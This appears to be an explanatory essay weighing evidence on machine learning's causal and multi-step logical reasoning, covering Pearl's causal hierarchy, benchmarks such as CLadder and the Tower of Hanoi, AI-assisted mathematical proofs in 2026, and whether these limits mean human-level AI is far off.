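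The expression do(x) means that someone sets X to x from outside, as an experimenter does. The last formula gives the probability that Y would have been y if X had been x, given that X was in fact x′ and Y was y′.

A shop's sales records can show that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss, but not what would happen if the shop doubled its prices. Earlier price rises happened in other circumstances, perhaps when demand was already high.

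Pearl argued that a deep learning network that adjusts its parameters to fit observed data stays at the level of association, whatever quantity it optimises. He made an exception for learners that act, such as a child who learns what its actions do by playing with things, or a planning program that learns by trying out moves. But he wrote that no learning machine of the time could answer questions about interventions it had not encountered before, such as a ban on cigarettes.

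### Two coins that always match

Suppose thousands of records show that two coins, X and Y, always match, with both heads half the time and both tails the other half. X might land at random and a mechanism might then turn Y to match it, or Y might land at random and the mechanism might turn X. A hidden switch might instead set both. All three arrangements produce the same records.

Now someone sets X to heads by hand. If X causes Y, then Y also comes up heads. If Y causes X, or if the switch sets both, Y goes on landing as before. In that order, the three arrangements give

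$$P(Y=\text{heads} \mid do(X=\text{heads})) = 1,\quad \tfrac12,\quad \tfrac12$$

Setting Y by hand would separate the remaining two arrangements, because X would change with Y only if Y causes X. A few trials of each kind would therefore identify the correct arrangement, while a million more records would not help.

Experiments have a similar limit. Imagine a drug trial in which half of the treated patients recover, and so do half of the untreated patients. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure everyone who would have stayed ill and keep everyone else ill. The trial's results are the same in both cases, but a treated patient who recovered would have recovered anyway in the first case and stayed ill in the second. The trial can't distinguish the two cases because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment.

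Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues proved in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2020) that these examples are typical. Their causal hierarchy theorem shows that, for almost every system of causes and effects, data from one level leave some questions at the higher levels open. "Almost every" means that a system whose numerical details were drawn at random would have zero probability of being an exception. According to *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021), the step from observation to intervention has no exceptions.

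Under the theorem, no method can use observations alone, with no assumptions about causes, to work out what every intervention would do. More data and computing power don't help. This limit would end machine learning's prospects of reasoning about cause and effect if machines could only observe, if their data contained no causal information, or if people could get around the limit in a way machines can't.

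### Why the theorem doesn't settle the matter

People are under the same limit. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are severely ill, and doctors give a drug to 80% of them but only 20% of the others. Among the severely ill, 50% recover with the drug and 40% without it. Among the mildly ill, the figures are 90% and 80%. Overall, 58% of the patients who took the drug recovered, compared with 72% of those who did not, so the drug looks harmful. Pearl's theory offers a correction:

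$$P(Y \mid do(X)) = \sum_z P(Y \mid X, Z=z)\,P(Z=z)$$

Here Z is how ill the patient was. Severe and mild cases each make up half of the patients, so the formula weights them equally. It gives a recovery rate of 70% with the drug and 60% without it, so the drug does help.

This answer is correct only if nothing except severity affects both who gets the drug and who recovers. Pearl notes that such data cannot confirm or refute that assumption. A statistician has to base it on other knowledge, usually of how hospitals work.

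Machines can also act on their environment. Bareinboim and colleagues place learning from fixed data at the level of association, but reinforcement learning at the level of intervention. Even the Atari network of 2015 intervened each time it pressed a button, and a language model intervenes when it changes a line of code and runs the program again.

Pretraining is passive, but much of the training text describes what happened when other people intervened. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) calls this a loophole in the theorem. Its example is the effect of altitude on temperature. A learner would need some assumptions to infer the direction of this effect from measurements taken in many towns, but it could also read an encyclopedia article that states it.

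### Recalling known causes

Kıcıman and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, gave models the names of two quantities, such as altitude and temperature, and asked which one affects the other. GPT-4 was right about 97% of the time, 13 percentage points better than the best earlier method. The earlier methods used measurements of the two quantities but not their names, which is a much harder task.

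Zečević and colleagues think such results show models repeating their training text. For example, a country's chocolate consumption correlates strongly (0.79) with its number of Nobel laureates per head, and national wealth is a likely explanation. A model can produce this explanation because people have written about it. Zečević and colleagues think learning from measurements is closer to what we mean by understanding, and that a model that learns from text also learns the false statements in it.

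This is probably right about how the models learned these facts, but it is a weak objection to their usefulness, because people get most of their causal knowledge in the same way. Few people who know that smoking causes cancer have looked at the data. Zečević and colleagues also define a model as causal with respect to a question if it can give the right causal fact, wherever that fact came from, so recall is enough by their definition. For causes that people have often written about, the reasoning claim was already doubtful in 2023 and is hard to defend now.

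### Calculating effects

Some tests ask about invented situations, where recall can't help. The best known is CLadder, which *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes as 10,000 questions covering all three of Pearl's levels. Each question states which things affect which, gives some probabilities, and asks for a yes-or-no answer. A program that follows Pearl's theory computes the correct answers. The test's creators found it very hard for the language models of 2023.

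Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, used CLadder's software to produce 9,866 new questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and guessing would score about 50%. The random forest is a simple program that combines many small decision trees. Its only inputs were superficial features of each question, such as its length, a few of its probabilities and whether it contained words like "increase".

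| Type of question | Level | Random forest | GPT-4 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How likely an outcome is | 1 | 93.8 | 62.9 | 90.2 | 98.8 |
| Correlation | 1 | 90.4 | 63.2 | 65.6 | 93.2 |
| Misleading correlation (collider bias) | 1 | 100.0 | 62.5 | 73.1 | 69.7 |
| Average effect of an action | 2 | 96.8 | 98.5 | 97.4 | 99.1 |
| Direct effect of an action | 3 | 81.2 | 69.5 | 82.2 | 91.1 |
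| What would have happened otherwise | 3 | 48.6 | 67.1 | 72.2 | 93.4 |
| All ten types | | 86.8 | 71.0 | 84.4 | 93.5 |

The table does not show the pattern described in *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), a recent statement of the sceptical case, which says that leading models come close to perfect scores on CLadder's first level but fall well short on the other two. With reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol does worst on a type of question from the first level, and even GPT-4 did best on a type from the second.

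But high scores may not show causal reasoning, since the forest does well without any. Clarke and colleagues traced some of its success to flaws in the questions. In those about collider bias, the right answer depends only on whether the question includes "not". For most questions about average effects, comparing the first two probabilities is enough. CLadder has been public since 2023, so newer models may have learned such patterns in training.

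Clarke and colleagues then removed information needed to calculate the answers properly. Without the description of what affects what, five leading models lost only 0.6 to 4.2 points. Without some or all of the probabilities, their scores stayed 11 to 21 points above chance. Small changes in wording could also have large effects. GPT-5.2 always answered one question correctly, but was almost always wrong after the researchers deleted "hard" from "hard-working". The researchers conclude that the models most likely exploit superficial patterns.

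Their own figures leave room for doubt. On questions about what would have happened otherwise, the forest did no better than guessing, while GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning scored 93.4%, so the forest's features can't account for that score. The questions could still contain subtler patterns, since a model with only 3 billion parameters scored over 94% overall after training on 16,000 CLadder questions. Scores above chance on incomplete questions are also weaker evidence against reasoning than they seem, because many of the stories involve familiar things, and a model can make a good guess from general information about what usually causes what.

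The hardest result to explain comes from CounterBench, a similar test with made-up names. Every leading model, including GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning, scored between 48% and 53%, while the forest trained on CLadder scored 79.1%. If the models had relied on the same patterns as the forest, they should also have beaten chance. Clarke and colleagues accept that the models were probably using something else, but whatever they used did not transfer to CounterBench.

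Scores have risen on other tests too. *CausalDS* (2026) tests causal reasoning in data analysis. GPT-6 had pass rates of 96.1% and 90.4% in two comparisons on this test, while GPT-5.5 had 81.0% and 69.0%. This evidence suggests that current models can often do causal calculations, but nobody has shown that they do so reliably when the format is unfamiliar.

### From correlations to causes

Each CLadder question includes a description of what affects what. Working that out from data is closer to what a scientist does, and it is sometimes possible without an experiment, given the right assumptions. For example, suppose A and B are each correlated with C but unrelated to each other. If C caused both A and B, or if A caused C and C caused B, then A and B would normally be correlated. So if there are no hidden causes, A and B must both cause C.

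*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (2023) introduced Corr2Cause, a set of more than 200,000 problems. Each lists some correlations and a causal claim, and the task is to determine whether the claim follows. The variables have no meaning, so general knowledge doesn't help. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) reports that 17 language models, including GPT-4, scored close to chance. Models did better after training on the problems, but *Brain in a Vat* (2023) reports that they failed again when the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the text.

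The PC algorithm, which is decades old, can solve these problems. It starts by connecting every pair of variables, then removes the connections that the correlations rule out, and uses patterns like the one with A, B and C to work out which way the remaining connections point. In *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024) led five models through the algorithm with one question per step. All five improved, even when the variable names and wording were changed. The models could evidently do many of the individual steps but did not combine them without help. Models that reason at length may now do so, but this can't be judged from the 2023 scores.

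### Finding what switches on a machine

Scientists also run experiments, and psychologists have a simple way to study how people experiment. In a task that Gopnik and Sobel devised for children in 2000, a machine lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are placed on it. The learner has to find out which objects are blickets. *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023) explains that the machine and its vocabulary are new so that nobody can rely on what they already know, such as that switches turn on lights.

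Early language models were bad at causal reasoning. In *Imitation versus Innovation*, GPT, PaLM and LaMDA struggled to work out the rule from a written account of the evidence that children had produced. *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023) found LaMDA largely unable to keep track of the evidence, and suggested that such learning might require exploring the real world and might not be possible from language alone.

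Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, let both people and newer models choose their own tests. There were four objects, which the learner could put on the machine in any combination. Under the "any" rule, one of the right objects was enough to switch it on. Under the "all" rule, every one of them had to be there. With 16 possible sets of objects and two rules, the learner started with 32 hypotheses. A test that reduces N hypotheses to N′ provides

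$$\log_2\frac{N}{N'} \text{ bits of information}$$

Each test has only two outcomes, so four tests can separate at most 16 hypotheses, and no strategy can always succeed with fewer than five tests.

The "all" rule is harder to discover. If one object switches on the machine by itself, the learner knows that it is one of the right objects. If two objects switch it on together, the cause could be either of them or the combination, and the learner needs more tests to find out which.

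Fifty-one adults tried each rule, and each model attempted each rule 24 times. The table shows how often the adults and models identified both the right objects and the right rule.

| Learner | "All" rule | "Any" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 67% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 100% |
| GPT-5 mini | 63% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% | 79% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 33% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 25% | 75% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 4% | 46% |

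GPT-5 did better than the average adult under both rules. When it succeeded under the "all" rule, it made 10.4 tests on average, compared with 11.2 for successful adults. Samiei and colleagues stress that even strong models fell short of the top human participants, but they defined that group as people who made no mistakes, so a model could at best have matched them. However, the models' percentages are less certain than they look, because each model's 24 attempts were six arrangements repeated four times.

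In another part of the experiment, adults did better when they could intervene by choosing their own tests. Under the "all" rule, 69% of them found the right objects, against 45% of adults who only watched tests that someone else had chosen. A third group proposed tests but saw the results of another person's tests, and only 12% succeeded. The models did not consistently gain from choosing their own tests.

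With only four objects, a learner could try all 15 combinations without any strategy. The games of ARC-AGI-3 pose a larger version of the same problem, and GPT-6 Astra usually needed fewer actions than people when it could keep its reasoning between moves. The best models can therefore discover causes in small worlds where the same action always has the same effect. Whether they can do so in fields such as medicine and economics remains open. Effects there are uncertain and slow to appear, and a scientist may be able to run only one experiment.

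### Causal models and transfer

Pearl also argued in 2018 that a system needs a causal model of its surroundings to stay reliable when they change. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved a version of this. They considered an agent that sees some facts about its environment, makes a decision and receives a payoff. A shift then changes the environment. It may fix a variable at some value or alter it in a set way, for example by moving an object in a picture, and it may do so only with a certain probability. The agent's regret is how much payoff it loses by not deciding in the best possible way:

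$$\delta = \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}[U] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}[U]$$

Here U is the payoff, π is the agent's way of deciding and π* is the best one.

Richens and Everitt proved that if the agent has no regret under any such shift, then in almost every environment, someone who knew how it would decide in each case could reconstruct a complete causal model of everything that influences the payoff, including which variables affect which and how strongly. If the agent has a little regret, the reconstruction is approximate, with errors that grow in proportion to δ. Conversely, an agent with an accurate causal model has all it needs to decide well after a shift.

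The coins show how decisions can reveal causes. Suppose an agent bets on Y without seeing either coin. Someone announces that they will set X to heads with probability q, and will otherwise set Y to tails. If p is the probability that setting X to heads makes Y heads, then Y comes up heads with probability qp. The agent should bet on heads only when this is more than a half, which means

$$q > \frac{1}{2p}$$

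An observer can raise q gradually and note when the agent changes its bet. If X causes Y, then p = 1 and a perfect agent switches at q = ½. If X does not cause Y, then p = ½ and the agent never has a reason to prefer heads. The proof uses many such switching points to recover the whole model.

Richens and Everitt illustrate the theorem with a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment. The doctor has to judge immediately who is most at risk, without experimenting first. The doctor therefore needs to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. A medical AI that did the job equally well would need the same knowledge.

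The assumptions are demanding, because the agent must cope with shifts in every variable of the environment, which no doctor or existing AI system can do. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer shifts to have learned only part of the causal model. They also assume that the agent knows which shift has occurred. An agent that copes without knowing this has a harder task, so it needs at least as much causal knowledge. The proof does not cover cases where the agent's decision changes the environment its payoff depends on, as a move in a game does, but Richens and Everitt think it could be extended to them.

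The theorem holds no matter how the agent was built or trained, so it supports Pearl's view that causal knowledge is necessary. But it gives no reason to think engineers have to build that knowledge in. Richens and Everitt point out that training in many environments rewards an agent for learning causes.

If they are right, the claim about transfer and the claim about causal reasoning are partly the same. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin had failed to learn what brought the reward, and moving the coin in a few training levels helped because it was in effect an intervention. The training data has to include this kind of variety, or the agent has to create it by acting. A network trained only on records of the matching coins cannot learn what Y will do when someone sets X by hand, however large it is, but a much smaller network could learn this by setting X itself a few times.

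## Can machine learning systems reason logically over many steps?

Marcus asked for symbolic structure, meaning rules that hold for any content. For example, anyone who accepts "if A, then B" and also accepts A has to accept B, whether A is about rain or imaginary animals. Critics also expect a reasoner to build each step on the ones before it, as in long multiplication, and to give the same answer regardless of how the question is worded. Rewording made little difference to the better models on school mathematics problems, so most of the remaining dispute is about unfamiliar content and long chains of steps.

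### Roses, cards and beer

Many people accept the argument "All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers" because its conclusion is true, although the same reasoning would prove that dogs are flowers. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Dasgupta et al., 2022) examines whether language models make the same kind of mistake.

One of their tests was the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, K, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To test the rule, someone has to turn over the D and the 7, since only a D paired with a number other than 3 would break it. About one person in ten gets this right. Far more do when the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over a certain age, which has the same logical form.

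The models also reasoned better when the content was familiar or the conclusion believable. This supports the critics' view that the models weren't applying rules independently of content, but it is weak evidence that models differ from people.

### Long multiplication

A person who has learned long multiplication can use it on numbers of any length, given enough paper. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) found in *Faith and Fate* that ChatGPT got only 55% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right and GPT-4 got 59%. They then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it was trained on but failed on larger ones. Training on worked solutions didn't fix this, and neither did going through the problems 60 times, at a cost of $50,000. Logic puzzles about who lives in which house showed the same pattern.

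The mistakes suggested that the model was taking shortcuts. Models often got the last digit of a product right when the rest was wrong, and that digit depends only on the last digits of the two numbers. On one type of problem that GPT-3 hadn't practised, 82.3% of its correct answers had at least one error in the working, so it can't have got those answers by following its own steps.

Dziri and colleagues also gave a mathematical reason to expect trouble with long problems. If a system gets each step right 99% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, its chance of completing 100 steps correctly is

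$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

Their more general result allows for some recovery. Let sₙ be the probability that the system is right after n steps, ε the chance of an error at each step, and c the highest chance of getting back to the right value after a mistake. Then

$$s_n \le (1-\varepsilon-c)\,s_{n-1}+c$$

and as n grows, the upper limit on sₙ approaches c/(c + ε). They assumed that c is much smaller than ε, because a wrong intermediate value would lead back to the right one only by luck. The limit is then close to zero. But a system that checks its work can recover without luck. If ε is 0.01 and the system corrects half of its mistakes at the next step, the limit is 98%, however long the problem is. The proof therefore shows that long reasoning requires error correction, but not that language models can't learn it.

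### Writing the steps down

A language model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token it produces. If it has to answer 38 × 47 immediately, it must work out the first digit of 1,786 before it has written anything, although that digit can depend on carries from every column to the right. It has an easier task if it writes

$$38\times7=266,\qquad 38\times40=1{,}520,\qquad 266+1{,}520=1{,}786$$

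because each line needs only a small calculation, and attention lets the model look back at earlier results. The model can also check the answer. If it had written 276 in the first line, it would have got 1,796, and dividing that by 47 leaves a remainder.

From late 2024, developers used reinforcement learning to make models produce this kind of working much more often. Attempts that include a check or a second method earn a reward more often, so the model learns to include these steps more often. In the notation above, this raises c. A model with access to a computer can also write a program to do the multiplication, which makes ε almost zero for that step.

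Recent models can combine two or three facts without writing out any intermediate steps, according to a January 2026 post by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, cited in *Think Fast* (2026).

### The Tower of Hanoi

Another group at Apple, some of whom had worked on the study of reworded school problems, tested the new reasoning models on four puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They chose puzzles that they could make longer without changing the rules much, and used a program to check every move. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles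 involved jumping checkers and stacking blocks.

On the smallest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones, but both kinds scored zero beyond a certain size. The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, until they neared the point of failure. Then they wrote less, though they were usually well below their output limit. Giving them the solution procedure didn't help.

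A steady rate of error could explain some of this collapse. DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle, which takes 255 moves, 18.2% of the time. If every move was equally likely to be right, its accuracy per move was

$$0.182^{1/255} \approx 99.3\%$$

Nine disks take 511 moves, and at the same accuracy R1 would succeed about 3% of the time, or less than once in the 25 attempts at each size. One would therefore expect a sudden drop to zero even if the model was no worse at each move.

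Other results don't fit this explanation. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made over 100 correct moves with ten disks but made a mistake within the first 50 moves with twelve. In River Crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves, it made only about four correct moves before failing. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that it had seen fewer examples of that puzzle in training. If so, its ability depended on how familiar the puzzle was, as the critics claimed.

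### Impossible crossings and unfinished lists

Within days, Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, blamed the design of the tests. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds only three people, so the models had received zero on puzzles that could not be solved. Lawsen also argued that models cut long answers short to save space. When he asked for a program instead of a list of moves, several models wrote correct ones for Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, which would take 32,767 moves, although he ran too few trials to estimate a reliable success rate.

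The criticism of River Crossing was correct, and Apple's revised paper leaves out the impossible cases. The objection about output length is weaker. By Lawsen's own estimate of ten tokens per move, the models had room to write out a solution to Tower of Hanoi with twelve disks, but most of them failed before nine. Shojaee and colleagues also report that with eight disks, the first illegal move typically came after about 40 of the 255 moves required. Stopping early to save space would not explain these illegal moves.

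The program is harder to interpret because a standard solution to the Tower of Hanoi is in many textbooks, so a model could write it from memory. But writing the rule correctly and following it for forty moves without a mistake are different abilities, and people often have the first without the second.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated both puzzles, with mixed results. Models solved River Crossing with more than 100 pairs once the researchers used only solvable versions, but they still had trouble with Tower of Hanoi at about eight disks, even when they could give the moves a few at a time. The success with 100 pairs is less impressive if the boat holds four, because two pairs can then cross together and one pair can bring the boat back, repeatedly, without anyone leaving their own agent. Apple's paper similarly says that a boat for four changes the nature of the puzzle.

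### A million moves

In a transcript in *BeyondBench* (2025), a small model, Qwen3-4B, failed to recover from an error in the seven-disk Tower of Hanoi. It made 22 correct moves, then an invalid one, putting disk 5 on top of disk 3. It made 40 more invalid moves and reported at move 63 that all the disks were in place, although the puzzle takes at least 127 moves.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested models on a task that required no planning. Models received a list of words with a number for each, and at every turn they had to look up certain words and add their numbers to a running total. They were much more accurate at looking up or adding alone than at doing both repeatedly. They were also more likely to make mistakes when the input contained their own earlier ones, though reasoning before answering largely prevented this.

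Small improvements in accuracy can make much longer tasks possible. Without recovery, the number of steps a system can complete half the time is

$$H=\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

where p is its accuracy per step. At 99%, H is 69 steps, and at 99.9% it is 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point makes the possible task ten times as long.

The problem hadn't gone away by March 2026, when *LEAD* (2026) reported that accuracy still fell rapidly over long sequences of simple steps. Its remedy is to split up the task. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) took this approach to an extreme with 20 disks, which require over a million moves. A fresh call to the model handled each move, and the system repeated the call until one answer was far enough ahead of the others. Suppose each call is right 99% of the time, there is only one plausible wrong move, and an answer wins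 when it leads by four votes. The chance that the wrong move wins is

$$\frac{1}{1+(0.99/0.01)^4} \approx 10^{-8}$$

so the system would get through a million moves without a mistake about 99% of the time. This depends on independent errors, because extra votes don't help if every call makes the same mistake. The system also received the strategy in its instructions and only had to carry it out, so its success shows reliable execution and not discovery.

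### From olympiads to open problems

Mathematical proofs require logical reasoning over many steps. In July 2025, experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the competition's time limits. Olympiad graders confirmed DeepMind's score, while OpenAI had former medallists mark its answers.

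FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems from the institute Epoch AI, was meant to stay difficult for longer. The best score was about 5% when the set came out that same month. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored almost 98% on a corrected version. A program marks the final answers, so a high score doesn't guarantee that every step leading to them was sound.

OpenAI's models have begun to prove results that nobody had proved before. In May 2026 they disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points, and OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed. Scientific American reports that experts say two of the most exciting of the ten results used ideas from recent papers without proper credit. Using other people's ideas is normal in mathematics, but it makes the results weaker evidence of original thought. The programmer Simon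 Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems it had tried without success.

In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. The problem is whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit, and OpenAI's solution is a proof that they can. Mathematicians told NPR that they believed the 166-page proof was correct but had learned little from it (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026).

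A month later, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, so the manuscripts report progress on about 9% of them.

### What the proof checkers confirm

Many of these proofs are written in Lean, a programming language in which software checks that every step follows from earlier ones. Lean applies the same rules whatever a proof is about and however long it is, so a proof that passes can't contain a slip like the misplaced disk. But Lean confirms only the statement at the top of the file. Someone still has to check that this is the statement mathematicians care about, as Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* explains.

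OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof shows another possible gap. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the proof's Lean code doesn't match the written paper. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI suggests its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

The largest claim came on 20 November, when the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He chose the approach, and Claude supplied key steps that he said he didn't yet fully understand. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checkers, which accepted every step.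 The same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University published a stronger Navier–Stokes result, in which no outside force acts on the fluid.

The table gives the status of the main 2026 results in reports up to late November.

| Result | Computer check | Outside review |
|---|---|---|
| Ten open problems (OpenAI, August) | Lean versions published | Experts disputed the originality of two |
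| Navier–Stokes (OpenAI, September) | Lean, but the code differs from the paper | Mathematicians believe it is correct |
| 722 manuscripts (OpenAI, October) | Lean for many of them | Incomplete |
| Kakeya conjecture and Exponential Time Hypothesis (OpenAI, October) | None reported | Proofs public, no confirmation reported |
| Yang–Mills existence (OpenAI, October) | None reported | Not possible, as the proof is secret |
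| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge and Claude, November) | Lean, with several checkers | Steps confirmed, but no outside check of the statement reported |
| Navier–Stokes without outside force (Alpöge and Buckmaster, November) | Lean, but a numerical certificate is missing | None reported |

The October entries cover very different claims. The Kakeya conjecture is about turning a thin needle in as little space as possible, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis is about how fast any algorithm can solve a certain kind of problem. The Yang–Mills result is that a theory used in physics has a sound mathematical basis. It is still only a claim, and a committee of five physicists is holding back the 1,147-page proof until they are convinced.

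### Tools, search and the model's own reasoning

Shojaee and colleagues didn't let models use tools on their puzzles. They compared the tests with an exam in which students must integrate by hand. The teacher already knows the answers and wants to find out what the students understand. Testing without tools is a sensible way to study what a network can do alone, but it is less relevant to whether AI could do a mathematician's job, since mathematicians work with paper, software and colleagues.

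Lean also can't propose a proof. It rejects bad steps, but in these projects the model did much of the work of suggesting good ones and stating the problem correctly. A language model that works with Lean is close to the hybrid of neural network and symbol manipulation that Marcus asked for. He could therefore say the results support his view that exact rules are necessary, though they are evidence against the idea that networks can't learn to use such rules.

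Search raises a different doubt, because a system that makes enough attempts needs very little reliability. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, the probability that 10,000 independent attempts all fail is

$$0.999^{10{,}000} \approx 0.005\%$$

The same calculation gives the chance that a single chain of 10,000 steps contains no mistake when each step is 99.9% reliable. A long enough chain will almost certainly contain a mistake, but a search with enough attempts will almost certainly find a correct answer if there is a way to recognise one.

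OpenAI's first Navier–Stokes proof came from a huge search. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 10,000 agents wrote 130 billion tokens, roughly 650 times as many as a person hears and reads by the age of eighteen. Random attempts would never produce a 166-page proof, so the model must have been good at judging which steps were worth trying. Nearly all the October manuscripts, by contrast, came from one agent answering one prompt, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. These were long chains of reasoning by a single system, although OpenAI had attempts at 4,000 problems to choose from.

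### Reasoning without a proof checker

Less than a day after the October release, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also corrected 14 others. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative said about half of the results were released without full verification. Seventeen faulty papers out of 722 would be a low rate if no more errors were found, but nobody knows how many remain.

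Such errors are much easier to catch in mathematics than in most fields, and even there it can be hard. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), on an earlier set of ten research problems, says that correctness is difficult to establish without expert review. Medicine and materials science have nothing like Lean. A doctor may learn months later that a treatment failed, without learning which step of the reasoning was wrong. The difficulty of catching errors also makes training harder, because reinforcement learning needs a way to tell good attempts from bad ones.

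Understanding AI raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The proofs don't rule this out, because they only show that a model can sustain a long argument when it can test its steps. Some of that skill at noticing mistakes may carry over to other subjects, but none of these results measures c in those subjects, so they don't show how much. If c is close to zero there, a hundred-step argument about a patient or a lawsuit has only about a 37% chance of being sound, even when each step is 99% reliable.

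## Would these shortcomings mean that human-level AI is far off?

Even if current systems need far more data than people, transfer learning poorly and reason badly, each shortcoming would mean that human-level AI is far off only if four more things are true: the shortcoming persists as models improve, human-level AI needs the missing ability, known methods will not supply it, and the necessary breakthroughs are slow to arrive.

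If each of these four claims is 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Other things could also delay human-level AI, such as a shortage of electricity or a law against building it, so the remaining 59% is not the chance that it is near.

Whether a shortcoming persists depends on the ability. In March 2026, leading models could hardly play small games that came without instructions, but by September the best of them usually needed fewer actions than people. Nobody has shown a model learning a job over several months the way a new employee does, so that shortcoming seems more likely to last.

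### Birds and aeroplanes

Kokotajlo complained in 2021 that many arguments against human-level AI arriving soon rely on the same faulty inference, that it must be far off because the brain has some impressive property that evolution took a very long time to produce and nobody knows how to give to a machine. He replied that evolution tends to produce complicated, efficient and mysterious designs even when a crude one would do. In his view, brains would look just as they do now even if a simple network ten times their size were enough for transformative AI, so the fact that they have a property is almost no evidence that AI needs it.

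Kokotajlo's example was flight. A sceptic in the 1890s could have pointed out that birds soar for long distances without flapping and that nobody understood how. Kokotajlo had an assistant collect data on engines, and found that the first aeroplanes flew at about the time that engines matched bird muscle in power for their weight. He concluded that engine power determined the decade in which people first flew aeroplanes, though insight and experiment determined who did it first.

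He therefore asked sceptics who point to a missing ability to show both that transformative AI probably needs it and that researchers won't work it out fairly quickly once networks match the brain in size and length of training. He thought someone might be able to show both for data efficiency, though he wasn't yet convinced.

Flight is only one case, and Kokotajlo called it weak evidence. To show how easy flying becomes with powerful engines, he described a simple craft that he thought a low centre of gravity would keep upright, but he later learned that it wouldn't. He said the embarrassment made him take somewhat more seriously the idea that AI researchers are missing important insights.

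### Does AI have to learn as efficiently as people?

Cotra's 2020 report made the best-known case that AI would have to overcome these shortcomings to transform the economy. She saw two main ways a single model could make the economy grow ten times as fast within a few years. It could take over a wide range of jobs, or it could speed up research on other powerful technologies by much more than a factor of ten. In the first case, the model would have to pick up new skills at work as a person does. In the second, it would have to master a complex field with little help, because human researchers couldn't keep up. Both involve material that its training data would not fully cover.

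Her argument is about one model that does everything. She told Filan that transformative AI might come sooner than her forecast if many specialised models together had the same effect, and such models might not need to learn quickly.

Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI* gives another reason to doubt that AI must match people's data efficiency. If a person had to read every public repository on the code-sharing site GitHub to become a competent programmer, nobody would train them, because they would be old before they finished and could then work on only one project at a time. A company can train a model on all of that code at once and use the model in billions of sessions. Knoche agrees, and thinks jobs could disappear rapidly even if models always remained 100 times less data-efficient than people.

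The reply works for any task that comes up often enough. If F is the cost of the data and training for a skill, w is what a person charges to do the task once, and c is the cost of having the model do it, automation pays for itself after n tasks, where

$$n = \frac{F}{w-c}$$

Suppose a company spends $50 million on data and training for a model that does a task for $10, while a person charges $60. The company recovers its money after a million tasks. Paid preparers in the United States file tens of millions of tax returns a year, so a wasteful training run for that job could pay off within weeks. But if a thousand people each carry out some procedure once a week, recovering the money would take about 19 years, and the procedure might change long before then.

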